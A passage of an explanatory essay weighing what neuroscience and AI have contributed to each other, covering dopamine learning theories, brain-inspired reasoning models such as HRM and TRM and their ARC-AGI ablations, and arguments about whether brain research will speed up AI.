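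Supporters of the retrospective theory have since reported a result that is harder for rival models to explain. In *Memory erasure by dopamine-gated retrospective learning* (Jeong, Zsembik and colleagues, 2026), mice learned that each of two tones led to sugar half the time. The researchers then played one tone without sugar for five days, until the mice ignored it. This normally leaves the memory intact, and mice relearn the tone within a few trials. But when the researchers next gave several days of sugar after the other tone only, the mice relearned the first tone slowly. The retrospective theory predicts this, because every drop of sugar that the first tone did not precede weakens the link between them. Rival models, in which the mouse stores the loss of sugar as a separate memory, predict that the original memory survives. In a related experiment, suppressing dopamine neurons whenever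 sugar arrived preserved the memory.

Burke, Taylor and colleagues (2026), in *Duration between rewards controls the rate of behavioral and dopaminergic learning*, found that mice need proportionally fewer trials to learn when rewards are further apart, which TD learning does not predict. Mice that got a tone and sugar about once a minute needed 94 trials on average to learn the connection, while mice that got them every ten minutes needed 8.8. Both groups therefore took about the same total time, and the first group's extra trials made no difference. A modeller can make a TD system match each group, but only by setting its learning rate by hand.

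Few specialists now defend the formula exactly as Schultz and colleagues proposed it. *Explaining dopamine through prediction errors and beyond* (Gershman, Assad and colleagues, 2024) calls the original version probably too simple. It argues that modified prediction errors can explain several awkward findings, but that others seem to need a different theory. *Striatal dopamine signals errors in prediction across different informational domains* (Costa, Shimbo and colleagues, 2025) found that dopamine in rats also tracks errors in predicting neutral cues, before those cues are linked to reward. This result fits a prediction error that isn't limited to reward. Dudhabhate and Costa expect researchers either to improve TD learning considerably or to abandon it. Even if they abandon it, the formula will have been useful because it was exact enough for these experiments to test.

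### Distributional reinforcement learning

In ordinary TD learning a state has a single value, the average of the rewards that might follow, so a guaranteed reward of 5 has the same value as a coin toss between 0 and 10. In 2017 Marc Bellemare, Will Dabney and Rémi Munos of DeepMind published a method that learns the whole distribution of possible rewards. On a standard set of Atari games, its median score was 178% of a human player's, compared with 79% for DeepMind's earlier system.

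One way to learn a distribution is to use many predictors that see the same rewards but react differently to good and bad surprises. Let a⁺ be how strongly a predictor responds to a positive error and a⁻ how strongly it responds to a negative one. For the coin toss, its estimate V stops changing when the two pulls balance:

a⁺(10 − V) = a⁻(V − 0).

If a⁺ and a⁻ are equal, V settles at 5. A predictor whose a⁺ is three times its a⁻ is optimistic and settles at 7.5, while one with the opposite ratio is pessimistic and settles at 2.5. A payment of 6 would be lower than the optimistic predictor's estimate and higher than the pessimistic one's. Together, many such predictors capture the shape of the distribution.

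If dopamine neurons work in this way, each should switch from firing less than usual to firing more than usual at its own size of reward. In 2020 Dabney and colleagues tested this prediction with recordings from Naoshige Uchida's laboratory at Harvard. Electrodes had recorded 40 dopamine neurons while mice received one of seven amounts of water, from 0.1 to 20 microlitres, with no signal of which was coming. In standard TD learning all the neurons share one estimate, so they should switch at the same amount, apart from noise. The recorded neurons switched at different amounts, and each was consistent in where it switched. Neurons with high switching points also responded more steeply to good surprises than to bad ones, as optimistic predictors should.

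In a second task, odours signalled a 10%, 50% or 90% chance of water. Some neurons responded to the 50% odour almost as they did to the 90% one, and others almost as they did to the 10% one. Dabney and colleagues also reconstructed the distribution of water amounts from the neurons' firing in the first task, and the result resembled the real distribution.

Neurons can differ for many reasons, so a range of switching points is weak evidence on its own. The link between a neuron's switching point and its steepness is stronger evidence because the algorithm specifically predicts it. Researchers later studied the areas that receive dopamine. In 2025 Adam Lowet, Uchida and colleagues trained mice with odours that predicted rewards with the same average but different spreads. Neurons in the striatum, a major target of dopamine, distinguished the odours by the spread of their rewards. One of the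 striatum's two main cell types mostly represented the upper end of the distribution and the other the lower end. Destroying the dopamine supply disrupted this information but not information about the average. In 2024 Timothy Muller and colleagues had reported a similar mix of optimistic and pessimistic neurons in the prefrontal cortex of monkeys.

These results make it likely that brains represent more about reward than its average, but not that they learn the distribution with DeepMind's exact rule. The idea could also have come from neuroscience. In 2016, a year before DeepMind's paper, the neuroscientists John Mikhael and Rafal Bogacz proposed that the two cell types in the striatum could together learn how variable a reward is.

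### Backpropagation as a theory of learning in the cortex

When an animal makes a mistake, some of its synapses should change, but most of them are many steps away from the muscle that moved. Artificial networks have the same problem, and backpropagation solves it by calculating an error for every unit. For a unit j in the middle of the network, the error is

eⱼ = f′(aⱼ) × Σₖ wⱼₖeₖ,

where eₖ is the error of unit k in the next layer, wⱼₖ is the strength of the connection from j to k, and f′(aⱼ) is how much j's output changes when its input changes. In other words, a unit gets a large share of the blame if it strongly influenced units that were wrong.

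A brain is unlikely to do exactly this. The calculation uses the connection strengths wⱼₖ in reverse, but a synapse carries signals in only one direction. The cortex would need a second set of connections to carry errors back, with the same strengths as the first, and nobody knows of a mechanism that would keep the two matched. Errors can also be negative, while a neuron's firing rate cannot. And a computer can pause after making a prediction to calculate the errors, whereas an animal keeps seeing and moving. Francis Crick raised objections like these as early as 1989.

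Several proposals relax these requirements. In 2016 Timothy Lillicrap and colleagues described feedback alignment, in which the return connections have random strengths that never change. The network still learns, because its forward connections adjust until the random feedback changes them in roughly the right direction. The method matched backpropagation on handwritten digits, but in 2018 Sergey Bartunov and colleagues found that it did far worse on a large collection of photographs. A year later Mohamed Akrout and colleagues closed most of that gap by letting the return connections learn as well. *Online reinforcement learning of state representation in recurrent network* applies random feedback to the dopamine problem. Its simulated cortex of seven units learns a cue-and-reward task from TD errors.

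Other proposals concern how neurons could represent an error. In one group, feedback nudges neurons towards the activity that would have produced a better result, and each synapse changes according to how much the nudge changed that activity. Another group relies on the shape of pyramidal neurons, the main type in the cortex. These neurons receive much of their sensory input near the cell body and much of their feedback on distant branches, so they might keep sensory signals separate from corrections.

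For a long time, the main evidence that the brain learns by something like backpropagation was that networks trained this way resemble the visual system. This evidence is weak because untrained networks resemble it too. *If deep learning is the answer, then what is the question?* (Saxe, Nelli and Summerfield, 2020) points out that networks with random connections predict brain-scan responses almost as well as trained ones, with a difference of only about 5–10% in most visual regions. Much of the resemblance therefore comes from the network's layout rather than from what it learned.

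Valerio Francioni, Mark Harnett and colleagues tested the theory more directly in a 2023 preprint. They trained mice to rotate a pattern on a screen by changing the activity of two groups of four or five neurons. More activity in one group turned the pattern towards the target, and more activity in the other turned it away. The researchers therefore knew whether each neuron's activity should rise or fall, which is normally impossible in a brain. Signals in the neurons' distant branches carried information about reward and error, with a sign that depended on the neuron's group. Disrupting those signals with light impaired learning.

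The result suggests that cortical neurons can receive individual instructions, not just a single message broadcast to all of them. Backpropagation needs individual instructions, but many other algorithms use them too. In 2024 Yuhang Song, Bogacz and colleagues proposed one in which neurons first settle into the activity they should have after learning, and synapses then change to maintain that activity. In simulations this disturbed old memories less than backpropagation did. Neuroscientists have learned from backpropagation what problem the cortex must solve, but they have not established that the cortex uses backpropagation to solve it.

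### A feature found in an artificial network and then in mice

Researchers can also get a hypothesis about the brain by examining what a trained network has learned. A team led by Chris Olah at OpenAI examined InceptionV1, a network that classifies photographs. For each unit, they generated images that excited it strongly, collected photographs that did the same, and traced its connections to earlier units. One group of units responded to small patches with fine detail on one side and smooth, coarse patterns on the other. The team called these units high-low frequency detectors. These detectors probably help to find the edges of objects, even where an object and its background have the same colour, because photographs often show a sharp object against a blurred background.

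In a 2023 preprint, Zhuokun Ding, Andreas Tolias and colleagues described something similar in the mouse's primary visual cortex. They trained an encoding model on recordings and used it to design sets of images for individual neurons. The images in a set differed as much as possible, but all were supposed to excite the same neuron. The researchers showed them to mice and confirmed that they did. For some neurons, one part of the image had to contain a fixed pattern, while the other could contain many shifted versions of a texture. In natural photographs that excited these neurons, the line between the two parts tended to follow object boundaries where the fineness of detail changed.

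Dario Amodei, the head of the AI company Anthropic, cited this case in his essay *Machines of Loving Grace* (2024) as a mechanism that researchers found in an AI system before others found it in mice. (Olah and Amodei were among Anthropic's founders.) The order of events is right, but the example is less striking than it sounds, because the detector in the network was a more specific version of a kind that neuroscientists already knew. In 1993 Yi-Xiong Zhou and Curtis Baker described cells in the visual cortex of cats that respond to boundaries between textures, even where average brightness stays the same.

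The match also does not explain why the two systems agree. Saxe and colleagues note that the early layers of image networks learn filters that respond to lines at particular angles, much like neurons in the primary visual cortex. Photographs contain many edges and changes of texture, so any system that learns to interpret them may develop detectors for both, whatever learning rule it uses.

### The innocent-eye argument

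Olah's team could examine every connection in their network but still had to decide which patterns were worth naming. In *Just looking*, Gershman (2021) argues that neuroscientists always face this problem. Gershman is a Harvard psychologist who also co-wrote the Qian et al. and Gershman et al. defences of prediction errors. He takes the phrase "innocent eye" from the Victorian critic John Ruskin, who wanted painters to see patches of colour as an infant would, without knowing what they represented. Gershman thinks that no scientist can look at brain data this way, and that researchers recognise a principle only if theory has prepared them for it.

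Gershman argues that even Hubel and Wiesel's best-known discovery depended on a concept they already had. They had tried for hours to excite a cell in a cat's visual cortex when it suddenly fired at the moving shadow of a glass slide's edge. They were not testing a hypothesis about edges, but in Gershman's view they could not have described the cell without the concept of an edge. The concept may even have misled them. In 1968 they reported that some of these cells fire less when an edge extends too far, which is strange behaviour for an edge detector. In 1999 Rajesh Rao and Dana Ballard proposed that the cells signal the difference between the input from the eye and what higher brain areas predict. A long edge is easy to predict, so it produces little error. Rao and Ballard trained a network to predict images, and it developed both the preference for edges and the weaker response to long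 ones without anyone designing them.

Better software does not remove the difficulty of interpreting the data. Gershman discusses a 2015 study that used software to split activity in the human auditory cortex into components, without any hypothesis about what they would represent. Four components responded to features such as pitch, one to speech and one to music. The researchers could see that these were meaningful because they already knew about pitch, speech and music. If a component had matched nothing they knew, they could not have told whether it was a discovery or noise. In 2017 Eric Jonas and Konrad Kording applied standard neuroscience methods to a simulated microprocessor running old video games such as *Donkey Kong*. The methods found patterns but did not reveal how the chip worked.

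The distributional dopamine result supports Gershman's argument, although *Just looking* does not discuss it. Neir Eshel, Uchida and colleagues had already analysed the recordings from the water task in a 2016 paper, *Dopamine neurons share common response function for reward prediction error*, and had emphasised how alike the neurons were. Dabney and colleagues found meaning in the differences between the neurons because an algorithm had given them a reason to look for it.

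### Findings that surprised theorists

Schultz recorded the dopamine signal before anyone explained it as a prediction error, so Gershman is only partly right that theorists who already knew about prediction errors drove its discovery. Schultz was looking for signals related to movement, because Parkinson's disease destroys dopamine neurons, and found responses to reward instead. Montague (1996), writing with Peter Dayan and Terrence Sejnowski, later interpreted these responses as prediction errors, citing recordings from 1990 to 1993. The explanation was not obvious to others. Montague told the Cognitive Neuroscience Society that the paper was rejected seven times before it appeared.

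Other surprises followed the same pattern. In 2013 researchers found that dopamine rises gradually as rats approach a reward they fully expect, although the standard formula predicts no error there. A year later Gershman showed that the formula would produce such a ramp if value rose steeply enough near the goal. Burke and colleagues' rule about the time between rewards is a poor counterexample to Gershman. It was unexpected under TD theory, but the researchers had listed a proportional rule among their hypotheses in advance, and earlier work had suggested a related one.

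Neuroscientists discovered grid cells without help from machine learning. In 2005 the laboratory of May-Britt and Edvard Moser in Norway reported these neurons, which fire when a rat reaches any of a set of evenly spaced points that form a triangular lattice across the floor. The researchers had no theoretical reason to expect a lattice. To see it, they needed only a concept of space and a plot of where the rat had been. In 2018 Andrea Banino and colleagues at DeepMind trained a network to keep track of its position and found units with grid-like firing. Rylan Schaeffer and colleagues showed in 2022 that such units depend on particular design choices, which an engineer unaware of grid cells would have had little reason to make.

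So the argument holds up better as a claim about understanding than about observation. Researchers can see a regularity they did not expect. Hubel and Wiesel saw the weaker response to long edges, and the Mosers saw the lattice, but neither pair had an explanation of what the regularity was for. Explaining the response to long edges took 31 years, and neuroscientists still disagree about what grid cells compute.

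### Why AI would tend to have the idea first

An engineer needs that understanding because a pattern in the firing of neurons is not a design for a program. In the Brain Inspired episode with Summerfield, Gershman argues that researchers who collect brain data without a theory will produce little that an engineer can use. He adds that if they have the right computational theory, an engineer can build it without looking at the brain.

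If Gershman is right, AI researchers would usually have an idea before neuroscientists could confirm it. An engineer can try a newly written algorithm on a computer within days. A neuroscientist has to work out what it would look like in neurons, find an animal and a task that distinguish it from competing explanations, and make the recordings. Sutton published the general form of TD learning in 1988, nine years before Schultz and colleagues' paper. Neuroscientists took three years to find evidence for distributional learning in dopamine neurons, and were that quick only because suitable recordings already existed. Backpropagation became popular in 1986, and neuroscientists still haven't confirmed that the brain uses it.

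Summerfield accepted the dilemma on the podcast but thought it missed most of what neuroscience has to offer. Summerfield saw the field's main contribution as mature tools and approaches, such as knowing how to frame a research question and design a task to answer it, rather than theories of how the brain works. Those skills could help AI developers whichever field has the ideas first.

The order can also be reversed. The theory that prepares a researcher need not come from AI, since prediction errors came from psychology, and Mikhael and Bogacz were studying the brain. An unexplained regularity can lead theorists to look for an algorithm they would not otherwise have sought, as the long edges did for Rao and Ballard.

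The largest gap in the innocent-eye argument concerns software. Gershman accepts that a program could in principle extract a hypothesis from brain data that nobody has thought of, but objects that people would not recognise it as meaningful. An AI developer can also judge the hypothesis by building it into a system and measuring whether the system improves. Brain-tuning already works somewhat like this. The argument gives good reason to expect AI to lead wherever people have to understand an idea before using it, but it does not apply to methods that don't require that understanding.

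## What the brain contributed to recent brain-inspired AI systems

Some engineers still start from the brain and try to build what they find there. They usually call the result brain-inspired, a label that covers everything from a copied mechanism to a loose comparison in a paper's introduction. Four questions help to tell these cases apart:

1. Did a specific finding about the brain suggest the design?
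2. Do ablations trace the gain to the brain-inspired part? (An ablation removes one part of a system to measure what that part contributed.)
3. Was the idea available without brain data? AI researchers sometimes reach by engineering an idea that brain research could also have supplied, which is called independent rediscovery.
4. Do leading AI systems use it?

Accounts of what the brain contributed can differ even for a single technique. *NeuroAI and Beyond* (Zador, Fellous and colleagues, 2026) traces the attention mechanism in language models to the way the cortex gives more processing to relevant inputs, and lists it among the advances that each began as an insight "extracted from a specific neuroscience finding". But Dzmitry Bahdanau and colleagues, who introduced attention in 2014, were trying to let a translation program look back at the relevant words of a sentence instead of squeezing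 the whole sentence into one list of numbers, and that problem was enough to suggest the idea.

### The Hierarchical Reasoning Model

The Hierarchical Reasoning Model (HRM) is a good test case because its designers gave detailed biological reasons for it and other researchers then examined its components. Wang, Li and colleagues (2025) presented it in *Hierarchical Reasoning Model* as a small network for solving puzzles. Most of them work at Sapient Intelligence, a company in Singapore. Unlike a language model, which writes out its reasoning in words, HRM works on a puzzle entirely in its internal activity.

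It has two modules that run at different speeds. Let x be the puzzle, z_L the state of the fast module and z_H the state of the slow one. At every step the fast module updates its state,

z_L ← f_L(z_L, z_H, x),

and once every T steps the slow module updates its own,

z_H ← f_H(z_H, z_L).

The functions f_L and f_H are both four-layer transformers, the type of network used in language models. In the published experiments, T was 2 and each pass had two cycles, so the updates ran in the order fast, fast, slow, fast, fast, slow. The program then read the answer from the slow state.

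A network that feeds its output back into itself often settles within a few steps, after which further steps change almost nothing. HRM's two speeds are meant to prevent this. Each slow update gives the fast module a new starting point, so it has to settle again. An outer loop repeats the whole pass up to 16 times, carrying both modules' states forward, and training corrects the model after each pass.

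Wang and colleagues gave three main biological reasons for HRM's design. Higher areas of the cortex combine information over longer periods than lower ones. Brain rhythms differ in speed, from slow theta waves (4–8 cycles a second) to fast gamma waves (30–100). And the brain has many feedback connections, which let it refine a first interpretation. They also used biology to defend a shortcut in training. Ordinary backpropagation through a loop has to store every intermediate state, which a brain is unlikely to do, so HRM sends corrections through only the last fast step and the last slow one.

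The principles that the Hierarchical Reasoning Model (HRM) takes from the brain are general ones found in textbooks, and it is hard to identify a specific finding that determined any detail of its design. Gamma waves are roughly 4 to 25 times as fast as theta waves, while HRM's fast module updates only twice as often as its slow one. According to a footnote in the paper, the modules are conceptual abstractions and do not correspond to particular brain rhythms.

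The paper also compares the trained model with a mouse's brain. It uses the participation ratio, which measures how many independent directions a system's activity spreads over:

PR = (Σλᵢ)² ÷ Σλᵢ²,

where each λᵢ is the variance along one direction. If two directions have equal variance and the rest have none, the ratio is 2. If one direction dominates, it is close to 1. HRM's slow module scored about 90 and its fast module about 30, a ratio of 3 to 1. The corresponding ratio between high and low areas of mouse cortex is about 2.25. An untrained copy showed no such difference, so the model acquired it by learning. But the comparison came after the design, and Wang and colleagues say themselves that it is only a correlation.

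HRM attracted attention for its score on ARC-AGI-1, a set of puzzles that the AI researcher François Chollet published in 2019. Each puzzle shows two or three pairs of coloured grids, and the solver must work out the rule that turns the first grid of each pair into the second, then apply it to a new grid. HRM has 27 million parameters, thousands of times fewer than a large language model, and learned from about 1,000 examples. It solved 40.3% of the public evaluation puzzles, compared with the 34.5% listed for o3-mini-high, an OpenAI model of the time.

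### Which parts did the work

*The Hidden Drivers of HRM's Performance on ARC-AGI* describes a test of HRM by ARC Prize, which runs the benchmark. HRM scored 32% on hidden puzzles and 2% on the harder ARC-AGI-2. ARC Prize thought the first score was impressive for such a small model. It then changed one part at a time.

Replacing HRM's two modules with an ordinary transformer of the same size lowered the score by only about five percentage points, and even that gap may partly reflect HRM's heavier use of computing power. The outer loop mattered far more. One round of refinement raised the score by 13 points, and eight rounds roughly doubled it. Most of the benefit came from refining during training. A model trained with up to 16 passes scored over 15 points higher than one trained with a single pass, even when both had just one pass at test time.

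ARC Prize also found that HRM had learned less about puzzles in general than its score suggests. The training data included the worked examples, though not the answers, from the 400 puzzles used in the evaluation. When the team left the other 560 puzzles out of training, HRM's score fell only from 41% to 31%. HRM also identifies each puzzle by a code, and cannot attempt a puzzle whose code was missing from its training data.

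Another group, in *Hierarchical Reasoning Models* (2025), removed the slow module altogether and enlarged the fast one to eight layers. Performance was similar.

*Less is More* (Jolicoeur-Martineau, 2025) went further and dropped the biological account because it made it very hard to tell which parts of HRM helped and why. In the resulting Tiny Recursive Model (TRM), the slow state is the current draft of the answer, and the fast state is the reasoning that led to it. One two-layer network updates both. With 7 million parameters, TRM scored 45% on ARC-AGI-1 and 8% on ARC-AGI-2. *ARC Prize 2025* (2026) lists *Less is More* as that year's first-place paper.

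The ablations on a set of very hard Sudoku puzzles show where the improvement came from:

| System | Puzzles solved |
|---|---|
| HRM | 55.0% |
| TRM | 87.4% |
| TRM with two separate networks, as in HRM | 82.4% |
| TRM with one state instead of two | 71.9% |
| TRM with HRM's training shortcut | 56.5% |

TRM sends corrections through a full cycle of updates, while HRM uses a shortcut that its designers defended as closer to biology. Restoring the shortcut in TRM removes almost all of its advantage over HRM, so the shortcut made HRM perform worse.

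The fall to 71.9% with a single state looks like evidence for keeping two levels, but Glass, Zhang and Swoboda (2026), in *Simpler Tiny Recursive Models*, found a way around it. They kept one state and gave each of its channels its own speed:

s ← (1 − a)s + a·f(s, x).

A channel with a = 1 takes a completely new value at each step, while one with a = 1/49 changes very slowly. The program reads the answer from the slower half of the channels. This version beat TRM by 3.8 points on the Sudoku puzzles and by 5.4 on ARC-AGI-1. Separate modules are therefore unnecessary, but a mixture of speeds seems to help. Glass and colleagues think the mixture helps by making the network less prone to memorising its training puzzles.

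The strongest evidence for the original design comes from language. In *HRM-Text*, Wang, Liu and colleagues (2026) built a language model with a billion parameters on HRM's two-speed plan and compared it with an ordinary transformer that used the same computing power. The transformer scored 40.6% on MMLU, a broad multiple-choice exam. Training it only to produce answers, and letting it read each question in both directions, raised the score to 53.2%. Switching to the two-speed design raised it to 60.7%, a smaller gain than the one from the earlier changes, which have nothing to do with the two speeds. On a reading test, HRM-Text scored 82.2%, while two looped models without the fast and slow modules scored 76.2% and 79.9%. The design had a real advantage in these tests, though they come from the company that invented it.

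Engineers already had most of the ideas used in these systems. The Universal Transformer of 2018 ran a network in a loop and learned when to stop. Clockwork recurrent networks, from 2014, updated different groups of units at different rates. A high score on ARC-AGI-1 is also possible without either idea. Vakde's *44% on ARC-AGI-1 in 67 cents* describes a small transformer that was trained from scratch in an hour and a half on one graphics card and did about as well as HRM and TRM.

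### Where ARC-AGI scores stand now

General-purpose models have since outscored all of these small networks. As of November 2026, ARC Prize's *Results* lists OpenAI's GPT-6.2 at 98.5% on ARC-AGI-1 and 95.8% on ARC-AGI-2, and Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 at 98.5% and 93.8%. Nothing public indicates that either model uses HRM's design, although neither company publishes its models' architecture in full.

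Entries with small budgets also score much higher than they did. *ARC Prize 2026* (Faisal, 2026) reports that the winning entry in that year's contest, in which programs must run offline, scored 91.25% on ARC-AGI-2, up from 24.03% the year before. *No Silver Bullets for Top-Ranked ARC-AGI-2 & 3 Agents* (Frieder, 2026) describes another entry, which reached 87.22% on the public leaderboard. In that entry, several copies of an open language model write and test programs that might solve a puzzle, and another copy checks and revises the results. This improves a draft over several rounds, as HRM's outer loop does, but programmers have always tested and revised their code, so the resemblance is not evidence that the method was borrowed from the brain.

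The newest version, ARC-AGI-3, puts the solver in a game without explaining the rules or the goal. The score depends on how many actions the solver needs compared with a person playing for the first time. In March 2026, the best score by a leading model was 0.51%. GPT-6.2 now scores 100%. Scores also depend heavily on the software around the model. According to ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3*, the earlier GPT-6 Astra scored 62.7% when it could carry only its own notes from one move to the next, and 99.9% when the software also preserved its hidden reasoning.

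### Learning without forgetting

A network that learns a new task tends to overwrite what it knew before, a problem called catastrophic forgetting. In November 2025 Ali Behrouz and colleagues at Google proposed a remedy called Nested Learning. They noted that a language model has only two speeds of memory: its record of the current conversation changes with every word, and its weights stop changing when training ends. They compared the model to a patient with amnesia who remembers the distant past and the last few minutes but forms no new long-term memories.

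Their experimental model, Hope, adds a series of memory blocks between these extremes. One block might update after every few words and another only after thousands, so new information can change the quick blocks without immediately changing the slow ones. Hope did better than comparable transformers at predicting text and at finding details in long documents.

The biological argument again relies on brain rhythms of different speeds and is no more specific than HRM's. A better precedent is the theory of fast and slow memory that DeepMind had already used for its Atari system. Hope also builds on an earlier Google design with its own memory module and learns to modify its own update rule, so its advantage over a transformer does not show how much the range of speeds contributed. In 1987, Geoffrey Hinton and David Plaut had already given each connection in a neural network a fast and a slow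 weight, partly to recover old memories after new learning.

Leading systems mostly handle the problem more simply, by keeping notes. In the games of ARC-AGI-3, Frieder's agents write down confirmed rules and rejected guesses, then consult these files. Their weights never change during a game. Zador and colleagues regard such aids as workarounds that "simulate memory without implementing learning". That criticism is fair for skills that are hard to put into words, such as handling a slippery object, but less convincing for the rules of a game, which can be recorded in a written note.

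### Language models that use spikes

Most neurons in the brain are silent at any moment. A neuromorphic chip that copies this by calculating only when a pulse, or spike, arrives could save a lot of energy. *SpikingBrain* (2025), led by researchers at the Chinese Academy of Sciences, applied this idea to large language models. To build their 7-billion-parameter model, the researchers took an existing open model, Qwen2.5, replaced its attention mechanism with forms that need less computation, and trained it further on about 150 billion tokens. They then converted its internal activity into spike counts, about 69% of which were zero.

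Spiking is a specific, well-established feature of the brain, so SpikingBrain has a clearer biological origin than HRM or Hope. But its most impressive result owes little to spikes. Given an input of 4 million tokens, the model began its answer over 100 times sooner than an ordinary transformer would, because its attention mechanism needs less computation. The computation in standard attention grows with the square of the input's length. The model ran on conventional graphics chips, which gain little from the scattered zeros that spiking produces. The energy savings from spikes were estimates of what suitable hardware might achieve.

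AI companies have found other ways to leave most of a network idle. In a mixture-of-experts model, a small routing network sends each token to a few specialised parts, called experts. DeepSeek's V3 model, from 2024, uses about 37 billion of its 671 billion parameters for each token. The language model in Frieder's contest entry also has experts, along with an attention mechanism that skips most of the text. So Zador and colleagues' claim that transformers use all their parameters at every step, whatever the input, is out of date. Nobody needed to study the brain to see that leaving parts of a network idle saves power, though the brain is still much sparser than these models.

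### The case that larger gains lie ahead

These results don't rule out a bigger contribution later. HRM, Hope and SpikingBrain used general and mostly old ideas from neuroscience, and today's instruments are producing far more detailed knowledge. Zador and colleagues make this case in a paper that came out of a US National Science Foundation workshop, held in August 2025 for about seventy researchers and programme managers. They argue that larger models are unlikely to fix three weaknesses of AI, all of them problems that brains evolved to solve: it handles the physical world badly, it stops learning once training ends, and it wastes data and energy.

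**Data.** By their early teens, children have heard or read something like 100 million words. Meta's Llama 3 trained on over 100,000 times as much text. Surya Ganguli, a Stanford physicist who works on both brains and AI, regards this as one of the main things that AI could learn from biology. In many systems the error E falls with the number of training examples n according to a power law,

E ∝ n^(−ν),

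where ν is often small. If ν is 0.1, halving the error takes about 1,000 times as much data.

The brain's remaining advantage in data efficiency is that it acquires general knowledge from less data than a language model does. Zador and colleagues contrast a child who learns to recognise dogs from a handful of examples with a language model that needs the whole internet. But the child has already spent years looking at the world, and the model needs the internet's data only once, for its initial training. After that, it can often pick up a new task from a few examples. On ARC-AGI-3, the best models now learn unfamiliar games in about as few actions as a person does.

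Engineers are also narrowing that gap without brain data. In 2022 Ben Sorscher, Ganguli and colleagues showed that a system can beat the power law if its developers discard the least informative training examples. They derived this using methods from statistical physics and confirmed it on collections of photographs. HRM-Text learned from 40 billion different tokens, at least 100 times fewer than the models it was compared with, and much of its gain came from how its designers chose and presented the text. That is still hundreds of times more tokens than a teenager has encountered.

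Zador and colleagues compare the 50 gigawatt-hours needed to train a leading language model with the 20 watts of a human brain. The brain's figure is a rate, so comparing the two requires choosing a period of time. Over 20 years, a brain running at 20 watts uses about 3.5 megawatt-hours, so training the model takes as much energy as about 14,000 brains use in that time. But unlike a brain, a trained model can be copied, so many users can share the energy used to train it. Divided among 100 million users, it is half a kilowatt-hour each, which one brain uses in about 25 hours.

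Running the model takes additional energy. Google reported in August 2025 that a typical text request to its Gemini app used 0.24 watt-hours, which a brain uses in 43 seconds. Many people would take longer than that to write the answer, so their brains would use more energy than Gemini did. An agent that works for hours uses far more than a single request, so the comparison depends on the task. A small network can still need a lot of computation. *What Limits Recursive Reasoning Models* (2026) points out that reusing the same parameters in a loop reduces their number much more than it reduces the computation.

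The underlying argument about hardware is stronger. Most computers keep memory and processing apart, and moving data between them takes more energy than the arithmetic does. Synapses both store and process information. Ganguli adds that digital machines use energy to make every tiny operation fast and reliable, whereas neurons are slow and noisy and the brain still reaches a good enough answer. Exploiting that would require new chips as well as new algorithms. In the long term, Zador and colleagues want a machine that matches today's large computing clusters on less than a kilowatt.

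Robots are still far behind animals at handling unfamiliar objects. Zador and colleagues say that no existing system can make an omelette in a kitchen it has never seen. The gap has narrowed, though. In April 2025 the company Physical Intelligence showed a robot tidying kitchens and bedrooms in homes that were not in its training data, although it often made mistakes. Its controller, π0.5, was developed from a model that had learned from images and text.

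One proposal is to design a robot's body and its controller together, as evolution did. Tendons store and release energy during walking, which leaves the nervous system with less to control. A human fingertip has about 240 touch receptors per square centimetre, while many robot hands have very little sense of touch. These are persuasive reasons to build better bodies, but much of the benefit would come from materials and sensors, which engineers can improve without knowing how a brain works.

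*NeuroAI and Beyond* (Fellous, Cauwenberghs and colleagues, 2026), a longer report of the workshop, makes the bolder proposal that general intelligence requires a body, because the only examples everyone accepts have one. All those examples are also made of living cells, so the argument cannot show which of their shared features matter. Language models have also reached a high level in mathematics and programming without a body. The claim is more plausible for skills that depend on touch, timing and force.

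**Built-in objectives.** The fourth argument concerns what brains learn *for*. Anthony Zador has long held that animals owe much of their ability to evolution and that learning only completes it. In *A critique of pure learning* (2019), Zador compared the size of the genome with the amount of information in the brain's wiring. A human brain has about 10¹¹ neurons, each with at least 10³ connections, and naming the target of one connection takes about 37 bits. A full list would therefore need

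10¹¹ × 10³ × 37 ≈ 3.7 × 10¹⁵ bits.

The genome holds about 6 × 10⁹ bits, some 600,000 times too few to specify every connection in the brain. It must instead encode compact rules for growing a brain that is already good at learning certain things. Researchers who found those rules could give an AI a better starting point than random numbers. But developers already do something similar when they build a new system on top of a trained model, using the model's costly training as a substitute for evolution.

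Adam Marblestone, who runs Convergent Research, a non-profit that sets up large scientific projects, thinks the most valuable rules concern objectives. In a 2016 article, Marblestone, Greg Wayne and Konrad Kording proposed that different brain areas learn by minimising different errors, and that these errors change as an animal develops. AI researchers have spent much more effort on architectures and learning algorithms than on such objectives.

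Marblestone has since developed the idea using a theory by the AI safety researcher Steven Byrnes. Older parts of the brain, such as the hypothalamus and brainstem, contain inborn detectors and reactions. One detector might trigger alarm at a small, scuttling shape. The cortex learns to predict that alarm from other information, until the word "spider" alone can trigger it. A crude inborn signal can thus come to guide abstract thought. If the theory is right, a map of these older circuits would amount to a list of the training signals that proved useful during evolution.

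Current models also train on more than one objective. After learning to predict text, they usually learn from people's ratings and from automatic checks of whether a program runs or an answer is correct. But engineers choose these signals largely by trial and error, and the brain's objectives are mostly unknown, so this is where brain data could add most to what AI developers already have. The argument for borrowing objectives is also the least tested of the four. A fair test would train two systems that differ only in their objectives, with one set taken from a mapped brain circuit, but nobody yet has a good enough map. Many of the brain's objectives may also concern food, danger and social contact, which would do little to improve a coding assistant.

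### Who is paying for this

The clearest precedent is MICrONS, a programme costing about $100 million that IARPA, the research agency of the US intelligence services, began in 2016. Its stated purpose was to improve machine learning by working out the algorithms of the cortex. It produced a map of a cubic millimetre of mouse visual cortex, which neuroscientists now use heavily. No technique from the programme has become standard in leading AI systems, although the full results appeared only in 2025.

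The Astera Institute, a Californian non-profit founded by the software entrepreneur Jed McCaleb, supports both neuroscience and AI. Its Obelisk laboratory looked to the brain for ideas for building general AI. Flapping Airplanes, a start-up that launched in January 2026 with $180 million from investors, wants to train capable models on far less data. Its founders treat the brain as proof that this is possible, but feel free to use methods unlike the brain's. The money therefore pays for AI research, and would count as neuroscience spending only if the company began to collect or commission brain data.

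Zador and colleagues want a coordinated programme, which public funders may be asked to support, that would build a coarse working model of a mouse's brain within five years, a primate's within ten and a human's within twenty. They expect the human model to yield design principles for AI that nobody can currently work out from theory.

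## Whether the reversed flow lowers the risk of spillover

People who consider the spillover worry out of date reason from what brain research has done for AI lately to what it will do next. Their argument has five steps:

1. Machine learning now gives neuroscience more than it receives from it.
2. So brain research does little to improve AI at present.
3. Research aimed at whole brain emulation will do no more for AI than other recent brain research.
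4. When brain researchers do find something useful, AI developers will usually have it already.
5. So emulation research is unlikely to speed up AI by much.

### Testing the argument

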